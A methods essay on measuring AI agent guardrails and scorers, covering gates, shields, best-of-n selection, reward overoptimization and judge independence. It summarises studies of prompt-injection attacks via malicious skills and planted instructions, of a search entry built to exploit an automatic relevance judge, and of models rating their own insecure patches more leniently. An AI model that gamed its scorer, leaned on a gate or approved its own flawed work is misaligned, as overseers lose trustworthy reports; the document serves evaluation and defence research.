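The last two rows follow from the ungated total of 38 attacks. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the pairs whose result changed. With the 3B gate, 34 attacks disappeared and 5 new ones appeared, which is very strong evidence of a real reduction (p = 0.0000024). With the 7B gate, the result changed in 51 pairs, but 29 attacks disappeared and 22 appeared, so the total fell by only 7. That is little evidence of a real reduction (p = 0.40).

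Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking steers the agent into new attacks. This is plausible, since an agent whose call fails has to do something else, but the agent's results also vary without any change to the gate. Attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in 45 of these 389 cases in the first experiment and in 38 in the rerun, even though Ray had set the temperature to zero to reduce such variation. At least seven cases therefore came out differently. This variation may explain some or all of the five attacks that the 3B gate seemed to create, and the 7B gate's results would look much the same if the gate had done nothing. Comparing two ungated runs case by case would show how many results change by chance, and would require only one extra set of runs.

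What the agent learns from a block probably matters too. Hong and colleagues' guardrails returned an error message explaining which rule the call had broken. Task success rose in every comparison with the same tools, although the increase on tau2-bench could be due to chance. Based on the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that the agents used the messages to find a permitted way to finish the task. But their guardrails also blocked only calls that broke a specific rule, so the messages may not be the main reason their agents did better than Ray's.

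### Dividing the credit between policy and gate

A fully crossed evaluation runs every policy with each gate and with no gate. The simplest case uses the reckless and careful policies from the section on equal scores and a gate that misses 2% of harmful proposals.

| | No gate | With gate | Reduction due to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless policy | 60% | 1.2% | 58.8 points |
| Careful policy | 10% | 0.2% | 9.8 points |
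| Reduction due to the careful policy | 50 points | 1 point | |

Here, 58.8 points and 9.8 points are both correct measures of how much harm the gate prevents, and both depend on more than the gate itself.

Suppose a company starts with the reckless policy and no gate, and ends with the careful policy and the gate. Its harm rate falls by 59.8 points. If it installs the gate first, the gate gets credit for 58.8 points and the new policy for 1. If it changes the policy first, the policy gets credit for 50 points and the gate for 9.8. Whichever change comes first gets credit for an extra 49 points, because either change alone would have prevented that harm.

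One could average each component's gain over the two orders, which gives its *Shapley value* from game theory. The gate gets 34.3 points and the policy 25.5. These shares add up to the total gain, but they don't correspond to any choice the company faces. A company that already has the gate would gain 1 point by adding the careful policy, and a company that already has the careful policy would gain 9.8 by adding the gate.

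Ratios separate the effects of the gate and the policy more neatly. The gate cuts harm by a factor of 50 for both policies, and the careful policy cuts it by a factor of 6 with or without the gate, so together they cut it by a factor of 300. This assumes that the gate misses the same share of both policies' proposals, which should be tested by running each policy with and without the gate.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossing with real models. It pairs five open-weight models with three open-source defences, ClawKeeper, SecureClaw and Shield, and also tests each model without a defence. The overall score, from 0 to 100, gives most weight to whether harm occurred, and some to whether the agent recognised the attack and, where applicable, finished the legitimate task. These are some of the results the paper highlights.

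| Model | Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Shield | 41.5 | 49.5 | +8.0 |
| GLM-5 | Shield | 61.6 | 60.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | ClawKeeper | 50.0 | 55.3 | +5.3 |
| GLM-5 | ClawKeeper | 61.6 | 64.1 | +2.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SecureClaw | 47.6 | 44.0 | −3.6 |

Shield would look like a clear success if tested only on Qwen3.5-35B and useless if tested only on GLM-5. Part of the reason isn't visible in the combined score. On one set of attacks planted in emails, web pages and other material, Shield cut GLM-5's rate of unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 96.1% to 85.1%. The smaller differences in the table may be noise.

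Li and colleagues conclude that these defences can't replace a safer model, because the best defended result, 64.1, is far below the 83.9 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored without a defence. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the defence tests left out the tasks with no attacker and put long, multi-session attacks in their own category. GLM-5 without a defence scored 61.6 on that mix of tasks and 64.7 on the main one. The gap between 64.1 and 83.9 is probably too large for this difference to change the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged every run, including its own, but it wasn't one of the five models tested with the defences, so no model graded itself in that comparison.

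The score for recognising an attack is meant to separate the model's own judgment from the effect of the safeguards, but it doesn't replace a count of harmful proposals. On planted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 for avoiding harm but below 25 for recognising the attack. Li and colleagues suspect that such safety is fragile, though the model may simply have kept to the user's task and not commented on the rest.

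A crossing also requires a "no gate" condition that really has no gate. Li and colleagues ran eight models in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The frameworks' average scores were within two points of each other, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes. Li and colleagues attribute part of DeepSeek's drop to Hermes's stricter tool permissions, which made its exploratory calls fail earlier. Those permissions are in effect a gate, although nobody had listed them as a defence.

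Cost is the main obstacle to testing every model under every condition. Hong and colleagues put the price of a single benchmark run at about $80, so testing five models with each of three defences and with no defence would cost about $1,600, before any repeats. But the conditions don't all need the same number of cases. Policies are much easier to tell apart without the gate, so if the aim is to compare them, most of the budget should go to ungated runs. Gated runs on a smaller set of paired tasks can then show whether the policies react badly to blocks.

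### Policies trained behind a shield

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced an earlier form of this problem. A policy learns by trial and error, and some errors are too dangerous to allow even during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield*, a program built from a formal safety specification that stops the policy from violating that specification. The shield can come before the policy and offer it only safe actions, or come after it and replace unsafe actions with safe ones. Ray treats gates for language-model agents as descendants of the shield. Unlike a shield, which checks exact conditions in a simplified model of the world, a gate often relies on a judge that can be wrong.

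A policy trained with a shield may never learn to be safe, because it never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same mechanism as an advantage. In one of its examples, an agent has to cross a grid without being caught by an opponent. With the shield on, the agent soon reached the goal reliably. The paper explains that it could concentrate on the task instead of learning to avoid the opponent by trial and error. Because the agent never had to learn this, it may not be able to avoid the opponent once the shield is removed.

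*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a computer game where two snakes compete. The reward encouraged the agent to cut off the other snake, which meant taking risks. The researchers trained some agents with a shield and one without, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off.

During training, the agents with a shield did better than the agent without one. In test games with the shield on, all the agents performed about equally well. With the shield off, the agent trained without one beat all the others. A benchmark that kept the shield on would therefore have given the agents similar scores and not revealed the weakness of those trained with it. Penalising the agent by 100 points each time the shield blocked an action did not solve the problem. The results come from one game and measure performance in general, not only safety, so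 they show that agents can come to depend on a shield but not how common this is.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns that an agent will rely too much on the shield if the developer switches it off suddenly. It proposes gradually lowering the probability that the shield acts at each step during training, so the agent begins to receive the penalties for unsafe actions while it still has some protection.

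Before testing a policy with the gate off, an evaluator should find out whether the developer trained it with the gate on. If so, a high harm rate in the test is a realistic estimate of what would happen if the gate failed or the agent found a way around it. The rate is weaker evidence about the underlying model, which might have learned to avoid the same harm if trained without the gate.

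## When the scorer also chooses the answer

A component can decide a benchmark's result without blocking anything. It may pick the best of several answers, send the policy back for another try, end a search or guide the tuning of a defence. If it also grades the output, its mistakes affect the grade disproportionately, because it is more likely to pick an answer that it overrates.

### The best of sixteen equal answers

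Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and the scorer's rating of each contains a normally distributed random error. The ratings then differ only by their errors, so the top-rated answer is the one with the largest error, which is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero. The reported score rises by that amount, although the chosen answer is no better than the other 15.

| Answers to choose from | Average rise in the reported score, in standard deviations of the scorer's error | Real gain |
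|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

A developer who submits the best of 16 answers will therefore beat an equally good rival who submits one.

Real answers differ in quality, so selection usually brings some real improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, when quality and error are normally distributed, the real share of the apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. The best-rated of 16 answers then appears 2.50 standard deviations better than average but is actually 1.25 better.

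Having the scorer rate the chosen answer again removes the inflation only if its error in each rating is independent of the others. This is as unlikely here as it is when one component is both gate and scorer.

Systematic errors do more damage. In the inbox example, 30% of the careless policy's drafts leak account numbers in digits, 10% leak them in words and 60% are clean. The mail filter can't distinguish the last two groups. If it picks at random among the drafts it passes, about one chosen draft in seven (10 in 70) contains a leak. That is worse than the 10 leaks in 100 tasks that got through when the filter only blocked drafts, because another draft, which may leak in words, now replaces each one it rejects.

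### Retrying until the gate accepts

Many agents try again when a gate rejects their answer. For example, two policies might each retry until they pass a gate with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate.

| | Policy that proposes harm 30% of the time | Policy that proposes harm 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are harmful and accepted | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Attempts that are harmless and accepted | 66.5% | 85.5% |
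| Accepted answers that are harmful | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Average attempts per accepted answer | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| Harm according to the gate | 0% | 0% |

The 4.3% is 3.0 divided by 69.5, the percentage of the first policy's attempts that the gate accepts. Without retries, this policy would deliver harm in 3% of tasks, so retrying raises its harm rate by nearly half. As in the earlier examples, the gate scores both policies at 0%, but the record of attempts still shows a difference, because the gate rejects 30.5% of the first policy's attempts and 13.5% of the second's.

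These figures assume that every attempt carries the same risk, which is optimistic if the harm comes from particular tasks. Suppose the first policy always proposes harm in 30% of tasks and never in the rest, rewording its proposal each time, and that the gate has an independent 10% chance of missing each version. With unlimited retries, a harmful version eventually gets through in every one of those tasks, so the policy delivers harm in 30% of tasks. A limit of three attempts reduces this to 8.1%. Anyone testing a gate with retries therefore needs to know the retry limit and whether the harmful proposals cluster in a few tasks.

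### Search engines that rank with the judge's labels

Information retrieval offers the most direct measurements because researchers there use language models both to rank passages and to judge their relevance. Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that the two tasks are the same, so a judge's labels are just another way of ranking.

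Their data come from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The systems ranked passages for 301 queries. A language-model tool called UMBRELA labelled the passages for relevance, and human assessors did the same for 27 of the queries. Upadhyay and colleagues had earlier found that the two sets of labels produced nearly the same ranking of the 75 systems. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half, was 0.89. They concluded that the automatic labels could replace the human ones.

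In that round, a team called WaterlooClarke submitted an entry designed to exploit the automatic judge. The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by those grades. The entry ranked 5th when scored by UMBRELA but 28th when scored by the human assessors. The team hadn't used UMBRELA itself, so approximating the judge was enough to exploit it.

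Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing this. They re-sorted every system's passages by UMBRELA's labels and scored the results once with those labels and once with human labels.

| Systems compared | Tau, original rankings | Tau, after sorting by the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The −0.40 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only five systems. The two sets of labels ordered three of the ten pairs the same way, and a random order would match three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Among the top 15 or 20 systems, agreement was already weak before the re-sorting and fell only slightly after it.

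The inflation of the scores is much clearer. With the judge's labels, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant passages near the top. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels. Sorting by the judge's labels did improve the systems according to the human assessors, so the judge is a useful ranker, but its own labels can't measure how useful it is.

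In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) used a reference policy to address the problem. They took the top 100 passages that a keyword search returned for each query in two older TREC collections, and sorted them by the human assessors' labels. They also made damaged versions of that ideal order. Seven rankers built on language models sorted the same passages, and four Gemini models served as judges. These are some of the NDCG scores for the 2019 collection.

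| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the human labels | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.864 |
| The same, with first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a ranker trained for the task | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.689 | 0.712 |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, all seven rankers in both collections scored higher than the ranking that used the human answers. When a policy that uses the supposedly right answers scores lower than the policies under test, the scorer, the answers or both are flawed.

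Balog and colleagues take the human labels as the truth and conclude that the judges are biased towards rankers built on language models. That may well be right, but the human column is also circular. The ideal ranking comes first there because the same labels were used to sort it and score it. The experiment shows only that language models agree with each other about relevance more than they agree with these assessors. Scoring the rankings with labels from a second group of assessors, which were not used in the sorting, would be a fairer test.

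The study also shows that an evaluator could miss the problem by checking the judge only on rankings made from human labels. On the six rankings of that kind, Gemini 1.5 Pro's order agreed fairly well with the human one (tau of 0.60 and 0.87 in the two collections). Adding the keyword search and the seven language-model rankers lowered tau to 0.08 and 0.14.

### Selecting too hard

In the examples so far, selection has exaggerated a policy's quality without making the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues showed that stronger selection can also make the answers worse. They worked with *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then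 selected answers using a small model's ratings and used the large model to check the quality of those answers.

For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small model and its training data. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the policy's answers from its usual ones. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even as the small model's rating keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning against the small model produced the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

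The example of the 16 equal answers doesn't predict a fall. Normally distributed error makes selection less effective, but on average a higher rating still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues infer that either the errors have a different distribution or something besides random noise is involved. One possibility, suggested by the leaks in words, is that a very large pool will contain a few strange answers that exploit a weakness in the scorer, and hard selection will pick them.

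Larger reward models and more training data both helped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the truth.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much selection a scorer's training data can support. In a simplified model where the quality of answers is independent and normally distributed, they prove that the real gain can't exceed

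σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger pool of answers can't raise the limit, and more data raises it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

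Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The largest real gain at any n grew roughly with √log M. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, compared with 0.992), so the exact form remains uncertain. They chose the best n on the same 128 prompts they used to report the gains, which probably inflates the gains slightly.

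Both experiments used a model in place of the people, and the scores measured general preference, not harm. A safety evaluator therefore can't use the formulas to determine how many drafts are too many. But the formulas give a reason to check, at several values of n, whether a separate scorer still shows an improvement.

### A judge that steers the search for a better guard

A scorer can also choose between defences. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard for agents that load *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A malicious skill can lead an agent to leak a password while doing an ordinary task. SkillSonar, itself a skill, instructs the agent to check each sensitive action against the user's request, then go ahead, find a safer way or ask for confirmation.

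An automated search wrote the guard's final text:

1. The agent runs with a candidate guard on a set of malicious and ordinary tasks.
2. A judge reads each transcript, decides whether the attack succeeded and explains why.
3. A language model uses the scores and explanations to write three edited versions of the guard.
4. The search tries the new versions briefly and picks a promising one for the next full test. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a guard's attack success rate falls below about 5%.

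During the search, attack success fell from 30.0% to 7.8%. In the final test, with GLM-5 as the agent's model, it was 10.4% on new attacks from the four families used in the search, compared with 48.2% without a guard. On attacks from two families not used in the search, it was 11.5%, compared with 60.6% without a guard.

The same judge almost certainly graded the search and the final test, though Yang and colleagues don't state this outright. The paper describes a single procedure for evaluating a guard, uses it for both, and names one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for judging attack success. The only separate judge it mentions helped build the dataset. Yang and colleagues call the Qwen model "held-out", but they mean it isn't one of the models under attack.

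The search and the final tests did at least use different attacks: 95 for the search, and 52 and 59 for the two final tests. This matters because a search can select a guard that did well by luck. Suppose ten guards each let through 10% of attacks, and a search tests each one on 90 attacks and stops when a guard lets through less than 5%. The chance that at least one of the ten will pass is 38%. Testing on new attacks exposes that kind of luck, and here the rate rose only from 7.8% to 10.4%, so luck explains little of the improvement.

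Testing on new cases doesn't reveal an error that the judge makes consistently. If the judge overlooks a certain kind of leak, the search may favour guards that turn leaks it would catch into that kind, and those guards will also appear to succeed in the final test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge could affect their results, and they had people audit a sample. In the final evaluation, the auditors overturned 4% of the attacks that the judge had counted as successful and none of those it had counted as failures. This is good evidence that the judge didn't miss many successful attacks, but the auditors applied the same written criteria, so they wouldn't have counted harm that the criteria leave out.

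The guard clearly helps, but 10% is an optimistic estimate of how many attacks get through, because more succeeded in two tougher tests. When an attacker could revise its skills three times against the finished guard, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% without a guard. On SkillSafetyBench, which other researchers developed, the guard reduced attack success from 93.3% to 52.9%.

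Selection inflated the attacks' success rate in this dataset. Yang and colleagues kept an attack only if it had succeeded once, so the success rate at selection was 100%. When they ran the attacks again without a guard, the rate was 48.2% for one test set and 60.6% for the other. Some attacks had probably succeeded by luck, and the auditors found that 12% of the construction-stage successes they checked weren't real. Comparing the guard's results with the original 100% would have credited the guard with a drop that happened without it. Yang and colleagues avoided this mistake by rerunning the attacks.

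### Repairing a gate on the cases that test it

A person can also do the selecting. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (preprint, November 2026), Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues describe a gate for coding agents that checks commands, files and network connections with fixed rules. They tested it on 132 attacks and 120 harmless calls.

The gate blocked 124 of the 132 attacks. Hegelich and colleagues examined the eight misses and found that three could do no damage, because the system would have passed the dangerous text to a command that only prints it. The other five revealed gaps in the rules: a Mac program disguised as a Python file, three documents containing active scripts, and a cloud password written without quotation marks. The researchers added five rules and reran the same cases, and the gate blocked all 132. It blocked none of the harmless calls in either run.

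The second run is a regression test. It shows that the new rules work on the examples that prompted them, but it provides almost no evidence about other attacks. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 97% to 100% for the second block rate, but that calculation assumes that nobody used the cases to adjust the gate. The interval for the first run, 88% to 97%, is the one to use.

Hegelich and colleagues are open about this, calling the first figure "unfitted" and the second "conformance" and printing both in the abstract. But their charts put the 100% beside a list of simple text patterns that blocked 58 attacks and received no repairs. Comparing 124 with 58 is fairer, and still favours the gate by a wide margin. Even the 124 may overstate how well the gate works, because the same team designed the gate and the test cases, probably with the same attacks in mind.

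### Separate cases and separate scorers

Reusing the cases and reusing the scorer are different faults, and fixing one leaves the other in place.

| Final test uses | What can still inflate the result |
|---|---|
| The same cases and the same scorer | Luck, rules that fit only those cases, and the scorer's blind spots |
| New cases and the same scorer | The scorer's blind spots |
| The same cases and a new scorer | Rules that fit only those cases, and any errors the two scorers share |
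| New cases and a new scorer | Errors the two scorers share |

*Defense-as-Skill* belongs in the second row, with a human audit to reduce the risk. The repaired coding gate belongs in the first.

The evaluator should divide the cases into a tuning set and a final test set before any tuning starts. Near-copies, such as prompts written from one template, have to go in the same set, or the final test will partly repeat the tuning. Holding back whole families of attack for the final test, as Yang and colleagues did, is stricter. Once someone has read the failures on the final test and changed the defence, those cases have become tuning cases, and the next claim has to be tested on new ones.

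How much a second scorer helps depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first scorer's. With 16 equally good answers and normally distributed errors of the same size, the second scorer will overrate the chosen answer by an average of 1.77r standard deviations of the error, where r is that correlation. The inflation disappears if the errors are uncorrelated, but half of it remains at a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when the two scorers are closely related.

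A product can still choose among drafts or retry. If users will get the best of eight drafts, a test of the whole system should include that selection, and a different scorer should grade the chosen draft. A claim about the policy itself needs the result for the first draft alone. When comparing policies, the evaluator should give each the same number of drafts and retries and publish those numbers, because a policy with more attempts has more chances to benefit from the scorer's mistakes.

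## Building a scorer that does not share the guardrail's errors

A scorer placed after a guardrail only has to recognise the harm that the guardrail let through. A scorer that is accurate on harm in general can still fail on these cases if it misses the same kinds of harm as the guardrail.

Suppose a gate misses 2% of harmful proposals, and two scorers each miss 10% of harm overall. Scorer A's errors are independent of the gate's, but scorer B tends to miss what the gate missed. The table shows what happens to 10,000 harmful proposals, then applies the result to the reckless and careful policies from the section on equal scores.

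| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the scorer misses, out of all 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm the gate lets through | 200 | 200 |
| Part of those 200 that the scorer catches | 180 (90%) | 40 (20%) |
| Measured harm rate, reckless policy (true rate 1.2%) | 1.08% | 0.24% |
| Measured harm rate, careful policy (true rate 0.2%) | 0.18% | 0.04% |

With scorer B, the reckless policy looks nearly as safe as the careful one does with scorer A.

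If a developer validates the scorers on a general set of harmful cases, A and B will both catch 90%, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Even a scorer that misses all 200 cases the gate let through could catch 90%, since those misses would fit within its 1,000 errors. Comparing each scorer's verdicts with the gate's doesn't help much either, because A agrees with the gate on 88.4% of these proposals and B on 91.2%. The difference is only obvious in the 200 cases.

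### What has to be separate

A scorer is less likely to repeat the guardrail's mistakes if it uses different evidence, applies different rules, was trained differently and has no access to the guardrail's verdict.

Two components that read the same shortened record will both miss whatever was cut. In Im's experiment, the gate received the first 800 characters of each message, and the judge received the first 600 characters of each tool result. In one run, an order's status appeared at character 950, so neither component received it. The gate rejected a valid change because it couldn't confirm the status, and the judge passed the failed run.

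A scorer that uses the guardrail's definition of harm will miss whatever that definition leaves out, as with Hong and colleagues' guardrail, which defined its own violations. The scorer's rules should be based on the harm that the benchmark is meant to measure. But two scorers with different rules can disagree even when each applies its own rules correctly. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that the scorers commonly used in jailbreak research define a successful jailbreak differently.

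Training matters when both components are language models, because models can learn the same blind spots.

The transcript shouldn't reveal the gate's verdict to the scorer. Im left the drafts that the gate rejected, and its reasons, out of the conversation. The people who labelled the runs also didn't know whether a gate had been on, which model had acted or what any scorer had decided.

None of this makes a scorer accurate. A coin toss is independent of every gate.

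### Five kinds of scorer

The table lists the usual choices, from the most separate to the least, for a gate that is itself a language model.

| Scorer | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state or finished file | Harm that leaves no trace there, such as reading private data | A correct end state for every task |
| Fixed rules on logged actions | The right kind of action with the wrong content | A rule or label for each type of task |
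| Human labels | Details buried in long records, and violations of vague rules | Hours of reading by at least two people |
| Judge from another model family | Harm that many models overlook | Little per run, but people have to check it |
| Same judge with a new prompt | Most of what the gate missed | Almost nothing |

If the guardrail is a set of rules on tool calls, a scorer that applies those rules to the log repeats the same check and therefore the same errors. Even a language model would be more independent of the guardrail in that case.

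A final-state check can also pass a run in which the agent broke the rules on the way to the correct result. Im cites a study of tau2-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the rules even though the final state was correct.

### Testing scorers on the same runs

Im compared several of these choices on 2,160 tau2-bench runs, and two people labelled a sample of 120. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the rules, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The simplest scorer was a fixed rule that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The table shows results on the labelled runs, with the judges reading full transcripts.

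| Scorer | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check of the final state | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Fixed rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, also given the airline's or shop's rules | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

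Across all 2,160 runs, the small judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scorer only 56.2% of the time. Most of its errors were too lenient, as it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. Consistency between two readings by the same judge is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

A stronger model helped, but giving it the rules made it too strict. With the rules, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right. Giving the rules to the smaller judges made almost no difference.

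The fixed rule's perfect result on forbidden changes follows from how Im defines them. A run counts among the 11 if the people judged the decision wrong and the agent made a change that the task didn't call for. The second condition is the fixed rule itself, so the rule could not have missed any of them. Its result on all 53 wrong decisions is more informative, because it caught only 24, while the final-state check caught 40. In most of the runs the rule missed, a change was needed and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The definition of the 11 runs did not favor the judges, so their failure on those runs is meaningful.

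The final-state check requires the complete correct database for each task, and the fixed rule requires one yes-or-no answer per task. Scoring all 2,160 runs using the small judge with the rules cost $5.10.

The human labels also have limits. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed on task correctness in 84% of runs but on rule-following in only 65%. After they met to clarify the rule-following criterion and labelled that question again, agreement rose to 74%. No scorer in the main comparison matched these labels better than calling every run compliant would, so the experiment can't show which scorer is best at detecting broken rules.

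### A judge from another model family

The gate and all of Im's judges came from OpenAI. Using a judge from another developer may not be enough, because models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

To measure how often they do, one has to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases. An older measure, *error consistency*, subtracts this expected agreement:

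k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example at the start of this section, k is 0 for scorer A and 0.24 for scorer B. Scorer B misses four-fifths of the harm that reaches it, even though a k of 0.24 may seem low.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. They then tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and Goel and colleagues used those answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

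Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models resemble each other and should score highly. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was still statistically significant for each. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%.

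Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If this trend has continued, using a scorer and guardrail from different developers now provides less independence than it used to.

The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the favouritism. Its figures also don't carry over directly to safety judges, because it used exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier. It does justify choosing a judge by measuring how much its errors overlap with the guardrail's, since a judge from a different developer can still make many of the same errors.

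### The same judge with a new prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to make a second scorer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested what this changes. LLM judges read records of agents' behaviour and decided whether each was safe under a set of written rules, the "policy" of the title. Weng and colleagues reworded the rules by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the meaning.

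Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times to measure how much verdicts vary between identical runs, then subtracted that variation. As a control, they also replaced strict rules with lenient ones, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Extra changes after moving exceptions only | Verdicts that change when strict rules become lenient |
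|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' results, loosening the rules changed verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe, several times as often as meaningless rewording did. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to rewording as to real changes in the rules. Rewording did have a statistically significant effect on three of the five judges, though, and an effect of a few points can change the order of two closely matched policies.

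They also rate GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases. But rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so those changes are probably ordinary variation.

For someone building a second scorer, the verdicts that stayed the same matter more than the ones that changed. On average, a rewording left at least 91% of each judge's verdicts unchanged (the sum of the first two columns of figures), and presumably its mistakes too. Stricter rules change many verdicts, but they move the threshold without giving the judge any new evidence.

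The study gives some support for using a second model. For any two judges, both verdicts changed in fewer than one in five of the cases where at least one did. Errors caused by wording therefore seem to be specific to each model, so combining several judges might reduce them, though it would not remove errors caused by a gap in knowledge that the judges share.

The results also depended on the rules. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the first rule set and the most affected under a second one. An evaluator should therefore run the rewording test with the benchmark's own rules.

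### Asking a model about its own actions

A scorer is least independent when it is the agent itself, judging in the same conversation whether what it just did was safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared this with showing the same model the same action in a new conversation. They tested ten models on computer code and on tasks such as handling email.

For code, the test measured how well the ratings separated patches that worked from patches that failed, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one answer. Ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones. In another test,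 instructions planted in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch. The model was up to five times as likely to approve that patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

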